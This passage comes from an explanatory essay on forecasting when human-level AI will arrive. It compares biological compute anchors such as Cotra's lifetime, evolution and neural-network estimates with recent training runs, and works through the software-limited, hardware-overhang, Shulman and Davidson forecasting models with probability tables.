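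Cotra did not think developers could match a child's efficiency with the methods of 2020. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Children may also inherit useful expectations from evolution, for example about faces or the structure of language, which a model has to learn or a programmer has to supply. She therefore multiplied the lifetime total by a thousand to get a median of about 10²⁷ FLOP, with a wide spread around it.

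Companies could already afford the amounts of compute in much of that range, which she counted as evidence against the anchor. She reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP had been enough, someone would already have built the system and made a fortune from it. She ruled out amounts below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷ FLOP. She gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her final forecast.

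For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years or 10¹⁶ seconds ago. She assumed that an average ancestor had a nervous system like that of a nematode, a tiny worm, performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP every second, for a total of

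10²⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Alexander's retrospective puts this anchor at 10⁴⁵, which doesn't match Cotra's own calculation.

The evolution total is probably much larger than a developer would need. Evolution wasn't designed to keep populations small, and survival was a noisy test of an animal's abilities because it depended partly on luck. Cotra also pointed out that AlphaStar's training run, at about 10²³ FLOP, was equivalent to less than a second of evolution. But the total could understate what a developer would need, because it counts only the computation in nervous systems. Animals evolved in the real world, while a developer repeating the process might have to simulate an environment. Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10% of the weight and reserved another 10% for the possibility that even this total was too low.

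Most of the remaining weight went to estimates based on how neural networks learn. Here Cotra assumed a model that performs about 10¹⁶ FLOP for every second's worth of human experience, ten times her figure for the brain. Larger models need more examples, and the compute for training is

training FLOP = F × H × N,

where F is the FLOP for each second of experience, H is the number of seconds of experience in one example (not the H of the hardware formula), and N is the number of examples that a model of that size needs. She called H the effective horizon length. It is short if the model can learn from guessing the next word, and long if it has to carry out a project for months before anyone can tell whether it did well. Because Cotra could not rule out any value from one second to several years, the requirement could vary by eight or nine orders of magnitude for this reason alone.

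Cotra also considered a "genome" anchor, for a model with a long horizon but only about 750 million adjustable numbers, as many as the human genome has bytes. Such a model would need far fewer examples, but she doubted that researchers could design one soon.

### How the largest training runs compare

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That is 500 times Cotra's lifetime total and more than 1,000 times the total for ten years of childhood. It also exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of the range implied by Carlsmith's brain estimates. Grok 4 is probably no longer the largest run. Alexander says training compute has recently grown 3.6 times a year, and if that has continued, the largest run in late 2026 is around 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

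The comparison looks very different with known methods. The table uses the medians and weights from Epoch AI's summary, which gives a lifetime median of 10²⁸ instead of 10²⁷. Cotra's text gives the short-horizon estimate a weight of 20% instead of 15%.

| Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Multiple of Grok 4's compute | Multiple after five years of better methods |
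|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 20 | 0.08 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 200,000 | 800 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60 million | 250,000 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 20 billion | 80 million |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 200 trillion | 800 billion |

The last column allows for algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but Alexander puts the actual figure at about 200%, which cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Over the five years between her report and Grok 4, that comes to a factor of about 240. This correction may be too large, because researchers measured the gains on tasks AI can already do, and the compute needed for abilities it still lacks may not have fallen as fast.

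With the correction, Grok 4's training compute is well past the lifetime median, but no model has had an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had to infer from companies' behaviour that small training runs would not be enough. Developers have since carried out much larger ones, which provide direct evidence against the lower part of her range. A child's brain can learn to be a capable adult's with 10²⁴ FLOP, but much larger training runs using the methods of the past few years have not produced comparable abilities.

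For the remaining neural-network estimates, even the corrected gaps are large, from a factor of 800 for the short horizon to 80 million for the long one. So nobody has shown that existing hardware is enough to train human-level AI with known methods. The estimates don't show that it falls short either, because the gap depends mostly on the horizon length, and nobody knows which length is right.

The claim about the best possible methods has stronger support. If Carlsmith's plausible range is right, a child's brain does no more than 10²⁶ FLOP in learning what an adult knows, and training runs have already exceeded that. Evolution gives the child a head start, but what the child inherits has to fit in the genome's roughly 750 million bytes, which is tiny by the standards of modern computers. Finding the right 750 million bytes might be extremely hard, but once someone had found them, a training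 run of the present size should be enough. This argument fails if the brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, because a lifetime would then take 10³⁰ FLOP.

### Whether biological totals say anything about machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, rejects the whole approach. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) imagines a conversation with Moravec in 1988, just after Moravec has predicted that human-level AI will arrive around 2010. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations a second by about 2010, and they did so in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive around then.

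Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first but had no way to measure the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the prediction.

Yudkowsky is also confident that a good enough designer could build a human-level mind that needs less computing than a brain does. Neurons are slow, with a typical maximum of about 200 spikes a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things in parallel. A fast chip can do the work of many slow parts by taking it in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some calculations need the result of one step before they can begin the next. Neurons are also imprecise, and he estimates that the brain uses about half a million times as much energy as physics requires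 for its computing. Given that inefficiency, he thinks it very unlikely that evolution found an almost perfect algorithm for general intelligence.

Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation commissioned Cotra's report, agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of its details. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends it as a way to set bounds on when human-level AI will arrive. He argues that it can do this even if engineers never repeat evolution or copy how a child learns, as long as some amount of computing would very probably be enough to produce human-level AI. A cleverer method might need much less.

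Alexander's retrospective partly tests this dispute. He finds that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more compute and steady improvements in methods, as Cotra assumed, and that no change of approach has overturned her framework so far. But her median forecast, around 2050, was much too late, largely because she underestimated algorithmic progress. When another analyst, John Crox, put measured growth rates into a later model of the same kind, the model gave 2030. Alexander admits the anchors may have worked partly by luck, since errors in the highest and lowest ones roughly cancelled out.

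Yudkowsky's criticism is strongest against anyone who predicts a date from a biological estimate of the computing required, as Moravec did. It is much weaker against the claim that existing hardware is enough. If a well-designed mind needs less computing than a brain, then running a human-level system and training one with the best possible methods would both take less computing than the brain-based estimates suggest. But his argument doesn't support the claim that known methods are enough, because he says nobody knows how much computing those methods need.

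## What follows for dates if existing hardware is enough

Someone who thinks existing computers could produce human-level AI, given the best possible methods, can turn this into a forecast in four steps:

1. Existing hardware is enough.
2. So only the software is missing.
3. Someone could find the software at any time.
4. So human-level AI may be near, and if it isn't, nothing points to any particular later date.

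Even if every step of the argument is right, the forecast has only one peak, because a constant yearly chance of discovery makes next year the most likely year for it. Whether the forecast comes any closer to "soon or much later" depends on how hard the software is to find and whether that difficulty changes over time.

### Whether only the software is missing

Grace began her 2015 comparison of brains and computers with two possibilities. If the brain uses easy ideas, human-level AI will arrive as soon as a large project can afford a brain's worth of hardware and does a little work on the software. If the brain depends on big secrets that no realistic amount of hardware could replace, the date when hardware matches the brain hardly matters. Most possibilities lie between these, with hardware and software both helping somewhat. She concluded that human-level AI was disproportionately likely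 to arrive around the time human-level hardware did.

Hardware comparable to the brain may already be cheaper than a human worker. Using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, Grace calculated that such hardware became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. She wrote that if this point passed uneventfully, forecasters could rule out that hardware was overwhelmingly important, and might expect human-level AI later. In 2017, AI Impacts thought the hardware estimates still made human-level AI likely to come sooner than one would otherwise expect. But each year that sufficient hardware exists without human-level AI makes it less plausible that the software is easy to find.

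Earlier writers had used the arrival of sufficient hardware to set a latest likely date for human-level AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an argument that cheap hardware would overtake the brain within several decades, that the software would probably follow within another two, and that human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060. Counted from 2009, the two decades for software end in 2029. Sandberg's blog summary of the work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives a version that allows thirty years, which would end in 2039. Neither version supports "much later", but the number of years each allows is a guess about how difficult the software is.

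The software may also be missing because nobody has had enough compute to search for it. In 2017, the blog Bayesian Investor estimated that raising an AI to the level of a five-year-old would take one to three years of computing at the brain's speed, and that developers would need tens to thousands of attempts to produce one that matched an average adult. They would run few attempts in parallel at first and more as computing became cheaper. The author allowed 10 to 30 years between the first use of brain-scale hardware and human-level AI, and expected the yearly probability of reaching human-level AI to peak in the mid to late 2030s.

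The estimate depends heavily on the brain's computing speed. The author's central figure was 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, far above Carlsmith's plausible range. At that speed, a thousand attempts of three years each would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, they would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. If the lower figure is right, developers already have enough compute for all thousand attempts and don't have to wait for cheaper hardware.

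### Whether someone could find it at any time

Sandberg and Shulman thought a shortage of insights might be holding AI back. Researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so adding people doesn't speed up the work in proportion. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten. He pointed out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Progress since 2020 fits this account less well, because it has come mostly from more compute and steady improvements in methods.

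If rare insights are the obstacle, progress may be unpredictable, which seems to support the idea that the software could come at any time. But that is only true if a single insight is missing. If researchers need several, and each depends on the one before, human-level AI is very unlikely to arrive next year. Suppose they need k discoveries in sequence and have a chance p of making the next one in any year, with at most one a year. The probability that the last discovery comes in year n is

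C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to place the earlier discoveries in the years before n. When k is 1, the probability falls from the start. When k is larger, it rises until about year (k − 1)/p and then falls. The table assumes a 10% chance each year, starting in 2027.

| Discoveries needed | Most likely year | Early years | Middle years | Late years |
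|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| 2 | 2036 or 2037 | 8% | 53% | 39% |
| 3 | 2046 or 2047 | 1% | 31% | 68% |
| 5 | 2066 or 2067 | under 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

A forecaster who doesn't know whether one discovery is missing or many could get a probability distribution over dates with two peaks. But if she gives even odds to one missing discovery and five, the probability she assigns to each year falls from 5% in 2027 to 1.0% around 2050 and rises only to 1.1% in the early 2060s, too small a second peak to affect anyone's plans. If two or three discoveries are missing instead of five, much of the probability moves into the middle years.

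The yearly chance is also hard to estimate. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander lists the landmark discoveries behind today's language models. After multi-layer networks in 1967, the next is modern deep learning in 2010, followed by discoveries in 2017, 2022 and 2024. Four discoveries in the 57 years after 1967 is a rate of 7% a year, while three in the 14 years after 2010 is 21% a year. The chance of another landmark within five years is about 30% at the first rate and 70% at the second. The chance of human-level AI could be lower, since the next landmark might not be the last one needed. The list also leaves out ideas that led nowhere.

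Discoveries may have come faster after 2010 because researchers had better hardware. Bayesian Investor argues that much progress in algorithms comes from having enough computing power to test many ideas. For example, researchers were slow to discover the benefits of a simple function now common in neural networks because theory had led them to avoid it. If this is right, the chance of discovery rises as computing gets cheaper, so the most likely year of discovery is later than it would be if the chance were constant.

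The chance might also rise if current methods disappoint. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, discussing Alexander's essay, repeat his point that AI companies are mostly content to scale up what they have, but could all start looking for new ideas if scaling stopped working. One reader thought they were already working hard on every available approach. If the companies changed course around 2030 and the extra effort helped, the hazard could rise again after a quiet period and produce a second peak. But that peak would probably come in the 2030s, when a forecast of "soon or much later" has a dip.

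### What stored-up hardware would mean on arrival

If AI is software-limited, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they succeed, there may be enough hardware for human-level systems to think much faster than humans do, as Salamon (2011) pointed out. Hardware beyond what the first human-level system needs is called a hardware overhang. Its owners could use it to run many copies of the system, or faster or larger versions of it.

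Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level system will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, and they will have to wait for more before they can run many copies. If software is the obstacle, they will be able to run many copies at once. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, the rate used earlier, the same budget buys four times as much hardware after five years and about 250 times as much after twenty.

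If hardware is already far more than enough for human-level AI, an early arrival is less likely to be gradual. Suppose a human-level system needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a company's cluster can do a 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about four months. That cluster could run 250,000 copies at human speed, or 2,500 if each copy needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. So a breakthrough in 2028 could be sudden too. A large training requirement doesn't prevent this because, as *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* points out, the hardware becomes available to run copies once training ends.

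Nobody knows how much the extra hardware would improve the system. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017) notes that if the first human-level software needs little hardware, scaling it up immediately might produce a substantially superhuman system. But the group had not investigated how performance would grow with hardware. An overhang could therefore make a late arrival more disruptive, but it doesn't make that arrival more likely in any particular year.

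### What years without success teach

A forecaster who is unsure whether existing hardware is enough should become less confident with each year that passes without human-level AI. Suppose she starts with probability p that it is enough. If it is, developers have a chance h of succeeding each year, and if it isn't, they cannot succeed with it. After n years without success, her probability is

p(1 − h)ⁿ / [p(1 − h)ⁿ + 1 − p].

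With p at 50% and h at 10%, there is a 35% chance of ten years of failure even if the hardware is enough. After those ten years, her probability that it is enough falls to 0.5 × 0.35 / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5), or about 26%. The chance of success in the following year is then 2.6%, compared with 5% at the start.

If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that existing hardware is enough for human-level AI, how far ten years of failure should lower that figure depends on how soon she expected success. If she thought enough hardware would mean a 2% chance of success each year, her 50% falls to 45%. If she thought the yearly chance was 30%, it falls to 3%. Her original forecast for when human-level AI arrives also depends on the yearly chance. If the forecast starts in 2027 and she assigns the other 50%, where existing hardware isn't enough, to 2047 onwards, a yearly chance of 30% puts 42% on the early years,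 only 8% on the middle years and 50% on the late years. A yearly chance of 10% puts 20%, 23% and 56% on those periods, so the middle years get more than the early ones.

The argument from hardware therefore leads most easily to "soon or much later" for someone who expects the next few years to be a decisive test. That person needs a reason to think that the right software will be found quickly if existing hardware is enough. The fact that a brain runs on so little computing isn't such a reason, because it would still be true after a century of failed searches, which would show only that the software was hard to find.

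She also has to decide when the test began. If developers have had a 10% chance of succeeding each year since 2009, seventeen years of failure have already reduced her 50% to 14%. If the test began in 2025, one year of failure has reduced it only to 47%.

### Whether the search has only just begun

In an online discussion in 2025, one commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better kind of AI within five or ten years if language models fell short. Another replied that training runs on the scale of a human lifetime had only recently become cheap. A run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to about ten years of childhood, cost roughly $200,000 and would probably cost about $30,000 five years later. The second commenter concluded that anyone who expected human-level AI once researchers could afford many experiments of this size, along with much larger training runs, should take seriously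 the possibility that it would arrive in the next decade.

The price is plausible. At the hardware prices used earlier, the processors alone would cost less than $100,000 if they ran at full speed for three years, and idle time and electricity would add to that. A thousand such experiments would have cost about $200 million in 2025, which only a large company or a government could easily afford. At $30,000 each, they would cost $30 million. If researchers need many attempts at this scale, the years before 2025 are much weaker evidence than the count from 2009 suggests.

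The second commenter thought these reasons alone should not take anyone above about a 25% chance of human-level AI within ten years, although the success of language models strengthened the case, partly because a new approach could build on them. If current progress fizzled out, the same commenter would give around 20% for the next decade, depending on how it fizzled. Spread evenly, that is a hazard of about 2.2% a year. If that rate applies from 2027 onward, the resulting distribution has one peak, with 11% of the probability in the early years, 25% in the middle years and 64% in the late years.

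The sceptic asked why the requirement should be closer, in orders of magnitude, to one human lifetime than to the whole of evolution. The other commenter put some weight on both, but less on evolution because it seemed extremely inefficient. The sceptic answered that evolution also had far more data than a single lifetime, and worried that people had fallen into the habit of expecting human-level AI in about a decade even if the current wave of progress failed. By the end, they weren't sure they still disagreed.

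A forecast that puts weight on both anchors can have two peaks. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to lifetime-scale training being enough, with a 10% chance each year of finding the right method. She gives the other 50% to a requirement near the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ FLOP, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. After allowing for better methods since 2020, the largest training runs are about eleven orders of magnitude short of that anchor. The date of the second peak depends on how quickly developers close the gap.

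| Growth in effective compute | Bottom of the dip | Second peak | Early years | Middle years | Late years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every year | 3.2% in 2032 | 11% in 2037 | 21% | 73% | 6% |
| Tenfold every three years | 0.9% in 2045 | 3.5% in 2059 | 20% | 24% | 55% |

Tenfold growth every year, counting both larger training runs and better methods, is close to the recent pace. If it continued, the forecast would have one peak in 2027 and a second in the middle years, which would hold most of the probability. If growth slowed to a third of that pace, the first peak would still be in 2027, but the second would move to the late 2050s. The middle years would then average 1.6% a year, compared with 4.1% in the early years, but would still hold slightly more of the total because there are three times as many of them.

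## The argument from moving quickly through the possible compute requirements

Carl Shulman has an argument for early dates that works even if nobody knows how much compute human-level AI needs. What matters is how quickly developers are getting through the possible amounts. He set it out in a 2023 interview, which Patel published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*:

1. The compute needed to create human-level AI is unknown, but it probably lies between two extremes.
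2. Without better information, a forecaster should spread her belief roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude between them.
3. Since 2010, developers have crossed orders of magnitude about four times as fast as they did before.
4. So the chance of reaching the right amount in any one year is unusually high now.
5. When growth slows, that yearly chance falls.

Shulman doesn't spell out the fall, but it follows from the rest, and without it the argument would support only "soon".

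Shulman's lower extreme is the computing that a fruit fly's brain does in a minute, roughly what the first AI researchers had. He doubts that anyone could have built a general intelligence with so little, even though computers far outperform biology at a few tasks, such as arithmetic. His upper extreme is a brute-force repeat of evolution, minus the computation that a developer could easily avoid. For example, a developer can select for intelligence the whole time, and doesn't have to compress everything a network has learned into DNA at each generation. In the 2000s, he would have put similar weight on 10²⁵, 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations.

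The compute used for AI systems grew by more than 20 orders of magnitude, perhaps 24, between 1952 and 2023. Slightly more than half of that growth came before 2010. Assuming a total of 24, compute grew by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year before 2010 and about 0.9 a year afterward. Shulman expected the current expansion to cover, in ten years or so, about half of the remaining distance to the compute needed to reproduce evolution by brute force. Someone who thinks human-level AI is possible and spreads her probability evenly over that distance should therefore put about half of it on that period.

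He also broke the recent growth into three parts. Training budgets were doubling every six months, the amount of computing a dollar buys was doubling every two years, and better methods were halving the compute needed for a given result in less than a year. Rising budgets accounted for about half the total growth. A company that doubles its budget every six months spends about a thousand times as much after five years, so this part of the growth can't last long.

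### From compute to dates

Let x(t) be the logarithm, to base 10, of the effective compute in the largest training run at time t. Let p(x) be the probability per order of magnitude that the requirement is x. If developers build human-level AI as soon as they have enough compute, the chance that it exists by time t is the chance that the requirement is below x(t). The probability density at time t is the rate at which this chance grows:

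f(t) = p(x(t)) × dx/dt.

Here dx/dt is the number of orders of magnitude that developers cross in a year.

Suppose a forecaster spreads her belief about the training compute needed for human-level AI evenly over the next 12 orders of magnitude, giving each a probability of 8.3%. This range extends slightly past the evolution anchor, which is about 11 orders of magnitude away after allowing for better methods since 2020. She expects training compute to grow fivefold a year until the end of 2031 and then by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, close to the pace before 2010. For now, she ignores further improvements in methods.

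Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so the early years cover 3.5 of the 12 orders of magnitude and have 29% of the probability. The fifteen middle years cover 3 orders of magnitude and have 25%. The remaining 5.5 orders of magnitude, with 46% of the probability, are left for the late years.

Now she adds algorithmic progress of threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude, and assumes that it never slows. The early years then cover 5.9 orders and get 49% of the probability. From 2032, developers still cross 0.68 orders a year, so they reach the end of the range by about 2040. The middle years therefore get the other 51%, and the late years get none. The table also shows two cases in which algorithmic progress slows or stops in 2032.

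| What grows | Orders a year to 2031 | Orders a year from 2032 | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 29% | 25% | 46% |
| Compute and methods; methods never slow | 1.18 | 0.68 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Compute and methods; both slow in the same proportion | 1.18 | 0.34 | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Compute and methods; methods stop improving in 2032 | 1.18 | 0.20 | 49% | 25% | 26% |

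The middle period is three times as long as the early one, so human-level AI is more likely to arrive in the early period only if developers' speed through the range of possible compute requirements later falls by more than two-thirds. Slower growth in training compute isn't enough to cause that drop if algorithms keep improving at the recent pace, so algorithmic progress would have to slow too. Even if both slow, human-level AI is far more likely to arrive in the middle period than in the late one, because developers will have covered most of the range before the late period begins.

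The case that considers only training compute barely passes the test. If training compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, as it has recently, the early years have 23% of the probability and the middle years have 25%.

None of these forecasts has a second peak. Counting training compute alone, the probability density is 5.8% a year until 2031 and then 1.7% a year until 2074, when compute reaches the top of the range. Progress through the range could speed up instead of slowing down. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a guess of about six orders of magnitude of effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates a company's AI research, which would cover half of the range.

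The formula also assumes that developers succeed as soon as they have enough compute. If they need three years to learn how to use each new amount, the amounts they reached in 2024 to 2026 could still turn out to be enough. With fivefold growth in those years too, the shares in the first case change from 29%, 25% and 46% to 25%, 32% and 43%, so a delay of only three years makes the middle years more likely than the early ones.

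### Why the spread should be even

In an online debate about Cotra's report, a defender of spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude of compute argued that if a task is possible with 10⁴³ FLOP and impossible with 10²³, the natural first guess is an even chance that 10³³ is enough. A critic found this far-fetched, arguing that a repeat of evolution might work with enough compute but a cut-down version could be useless, and that neural networks are a different method that might stop improving before they reach human level. The defender answered that computer scientists often find ways to cut a calculation by ten orders of magnitude, and that a very slow method is often a sign that a faster one exists.

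The rule is a reasonable first guess, but it is meant for someone who knows only the two ends of the range, and forecasters know more than that.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, proposed a way to bring in other knowledge. ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude.) He asked what researchers could have built by the end of 2020, with the ideas of the time, if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016. A project that really used 10²³ FLOP could then have used 10³⁵.

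He described five projects. The first would train a game-playing system, with a network as large as a human brain, on tens of thousands of games and the whole internet. The second would run thousands of copies of a giant language model as a bureaucracy, dividing up tasks and checking each other's work. The third would evolve creatures in a simulated world, and its designers would have to be a million times more efficient than natural evolution. The fourth would search through engineering designs in very detailed simulations. The fifth would start from a brain scan and adjust the simulated brain until it did something intelligent.

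Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that at least one such project would have produced transformative AI. Cotra's median estimate of the compute required was about 10³⁵ FLOP, which implies a 50% chance. Kokotajlo estimated that raising that chance from 50% to 80% would make her median date about ten years earlier.

Some readers took him to be predicting a trillionfold increase in compute within a few years. In a reply to *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he explained that he was estimating only how much compute human-level AI would require, and that predicting the date also requires a separate forecast of how much compute will be available. Another objection was that he had designed the projects to use 10³⁵ FLOP, so they gave no reason to think 10²⁸ might be enough. He answered that someone who becomes convinced the requirement is probably below 10³⁵ should raise her probability for all the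 smaller amounts still possible, not just those near 10³⁵.

The thought experiment's result can't be checked, and Kokotajlo later accepted that performance might level off as models grow. But the disagreement has large consequences. Since 2020, better methods and larger runs have together covered about seven of his twelve orders of magnitude. Suppose one forecaster shares his 90% probability that twelve orders are enough, and another puts it at 50%. Each spreads that probability evenly over the twelve orders and the rest evenly over the next six. Both then remove the seven orders already covered, rescale the remaining probabilities to total 100%, and apply the growth in training compute from the first case.

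| Chance in 2020 that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough | Early years | Middle years | Late years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| 50% | 21% | 26% | 53% |

Both forecasts include a sharp slowdown, but neither makes the middle less likely than both the early and late periods. The optimist's probability falls from each period to the next, while the other forecaster's rises.

A spread with a hump can produce a real second peak. Suppose a forecaster's belief forms a bell curve centred eight orders of magnitude ahead, with a standard deviation of three. With the same growth in training compute, the probability she gives to each year reaches 2.5% in 2031, drops to 0.9% in 2032 as growth slows, and climbs back to 2.7% around 2054, when developers reach the amounts she thinks most likely. The early, middle and late years get 6%, 24% and 69%. If the curve is centred only five orders ahead,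 the second peak is in 2039 and the middle years get the largest share. So a hump produces two peaks only if growth slows well before developers reach the likeliest amounts, and if those amounts are far away, the early years get little probability.

### Where the range ends

The share for the late years depends heavily on where the range ends. If the easy savings Shulman describes cut the compute needed to replicate evolution by about five orders of magnitude, only seven of the range's twelve orders would remain, and the case with training compute alone would give 50%, 43% and 7%, with the last figure for the late years. If the range instead ended four orders higher than assumed, and so covered sixteen, the shares would be 22%, 19% and 59%.

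The probabilities that human-level AI arrives in the early years and in the middle years rise and fall together. The ratio between them stays the same because it depends only on how fast developers move through the possible compute requirements in each period. Growth therefore determines whether the middle years are less likely than the early years. Whether they are also less likely than the late years depends on the most compute that might be necessary, which is much harder to find out.

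Giving the range a fixed upper end also makes arrival certain by some date. If the probability is spread evenly over twelve orders of magnitude of compute, the chance of arrival within the next order of magnitude is 8% at the start, 17% after six orders without success, and 100% in the last order. A forecaster who thinks that even a repeat of evolution might fail should put some probability above the range, all of which belongs in the late years.

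### Whether compute is the right thing to count

Shulman's argument depends on the claim that compute limits progress. This has looked like a fair description since 2020, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds only two sharp changes in the history of AI so far. Training runs began to grow much faster around 2010, and time horizons began to lengthen faster around 2024, after developers let models use more compute while answering questions. The second change is a problem for anyone who counts only training compute, because that measure leaves it out.

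Effective compute also varies by task, which a single number doesn't capture. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on image recognition, where the compute needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Later research found that the speed of progress differs tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the available gains, and hard ones. The remaining gap may therefore be twelve orders of magnitude for one ability and twenty for another, and human-level AI needs all of these abilities.

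Compute and methods are also linked. More hardware lets researchers test more ideas, and Shulman pointed out that some techniques help only in large models. Progress in the two would therefore be more likely to slow down together than separately.

### What past failure should do to the spread

If probability is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude of compute that human-level AI might require, each one that developers cross without success raises the probability of success at the next. Shulman didn't apply this mechanically. He says that in 2005 he would have lowered his probability for the next five or ten years because no system looked close to human-level AI. By 2023, the rapid progress of language models had given him a reason to raise it.

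Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, counts failure as evidence that the task is hard. Each unit of effort since 1956 is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. In his main version, the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is

1 / (1/q + n),

where q is the chance he would have given the first trial. An old rule by the mathematician Laplace sets q at one half. As Epoch AI point out, the researchers who founded the field in 1956 would then have had to expect success within ten years with 91% probability. Davidson looked at how long other ambitious technologies took and chose 1/300 for a trial lasting one year. After 64 failed years, the chance for the next year was 1/364, and the chance by 2036 was 4%.

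He then changed what counts as a trial. The chance by 2036 is 8% if each trial is a 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and 15% if each trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run. Compute grows tenfold after 231 such increases, so growth of fivefold a year gives 162 trials a year, while growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year gives only 46. This is Shulman's point about speed, in a framework where each failed trial lowers the estimated chance that the next one succeeds.

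Davidson tried four ways of setting the chances for compute. An even spread over orders of magnitude gave the highest figure, 22% by 2036, and the others gave 11% to 18%. One of the others starts counting at 10²¹ FLOP, about two weeks of a brain's computing, and assumes an even chance of success by the evolution anchor of 10⁴¹. After x orders of magnitude without success, the chance of crossing d more without success is

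(20 + x) / (20 + x + d).

The largest training run in late 2026 uses about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so x is about 6.4. With the first case's growth in training compute, Davidson's rule gives the early, middle and late years probabilities of 12%, 8% and 80%, compared with 29%, 25% and 46% under the even spread. Both give the middle years the lowest probability, but Davidson's rule has no end point at which success becomes certain. Under his rule, the chance of success within the next order of magnitude is 3.6%, and it falls to 3.0% after six more orders of magnitude without success, whereas it doubles under the even spread.

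Past failure to build human-level AI counts for less in Davidson's framework than sceptics might expect. He argues that anyone who in 2021 put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 below about 5% did so mostly because they would have expected it to take centuries even before anyone had tried to build it. But failure still counts against confident forecasts of early arrival. When Davidson assumed that human-level AI would not exist by 2025, his combined estimate of the chance by 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

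Applying that lower figure today would ignore how much the effort has grown. He cautiously assumed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, but Grok 4's run already cost more than $300 million at the 2025 price used earlier. Many more compute trials have therefore taken place than that assumption implied. They count as failures so far, but the same growth means that more trials will fit into the next few years.

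The framework also leaves out how capable AI has become. Epoch AI thought in 2022 that this made its near-term figures too high, because AI systems were nowhere near human level. Systems have improved so much since then that the omission might now make the figures too low.

Karnofsky lists Davidson's longer-range estimates as 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. The probability rises by an average of about 0.5 percentage points a year up to 2036 and about 0.2 points a year from then to 2100. The remaining 80% is on dates after 2100 or on "never".

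## Whether compute growth will slow, and how sharply

Rapid growth in compute raises the chance of human-level AI in the early years, but the "much later" half of the forecast depends on that growth ending. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the first part of his series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that it will end. He had once doubted early dates because they seemed to treat the present decade as special, but he later decided that it is. He expected effective compute to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, compared with at most 1 to 1.5 orders a decade from Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips.

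In his view, developers can make most of these gains only once:

- **Spending.** A million dollars was once an outrageous sum for a model. By 2030, companies may own clusters of chips worth $100 billion to $1 trillion, which he considers close to the limit. After that, spending can grow only about as fast as the economy, at 2% a year.
- **Chips.** Designers have adapted chips to AI, for example by replacing 64-bit numbers with 8-bit ones. Once chips are fully specialised, they will improve at the ordinary pace.
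- **Methods.** Researchers find the easy improvements first, and companies will soon have hired most of the people able to look for the rest. He is least sure of this one.

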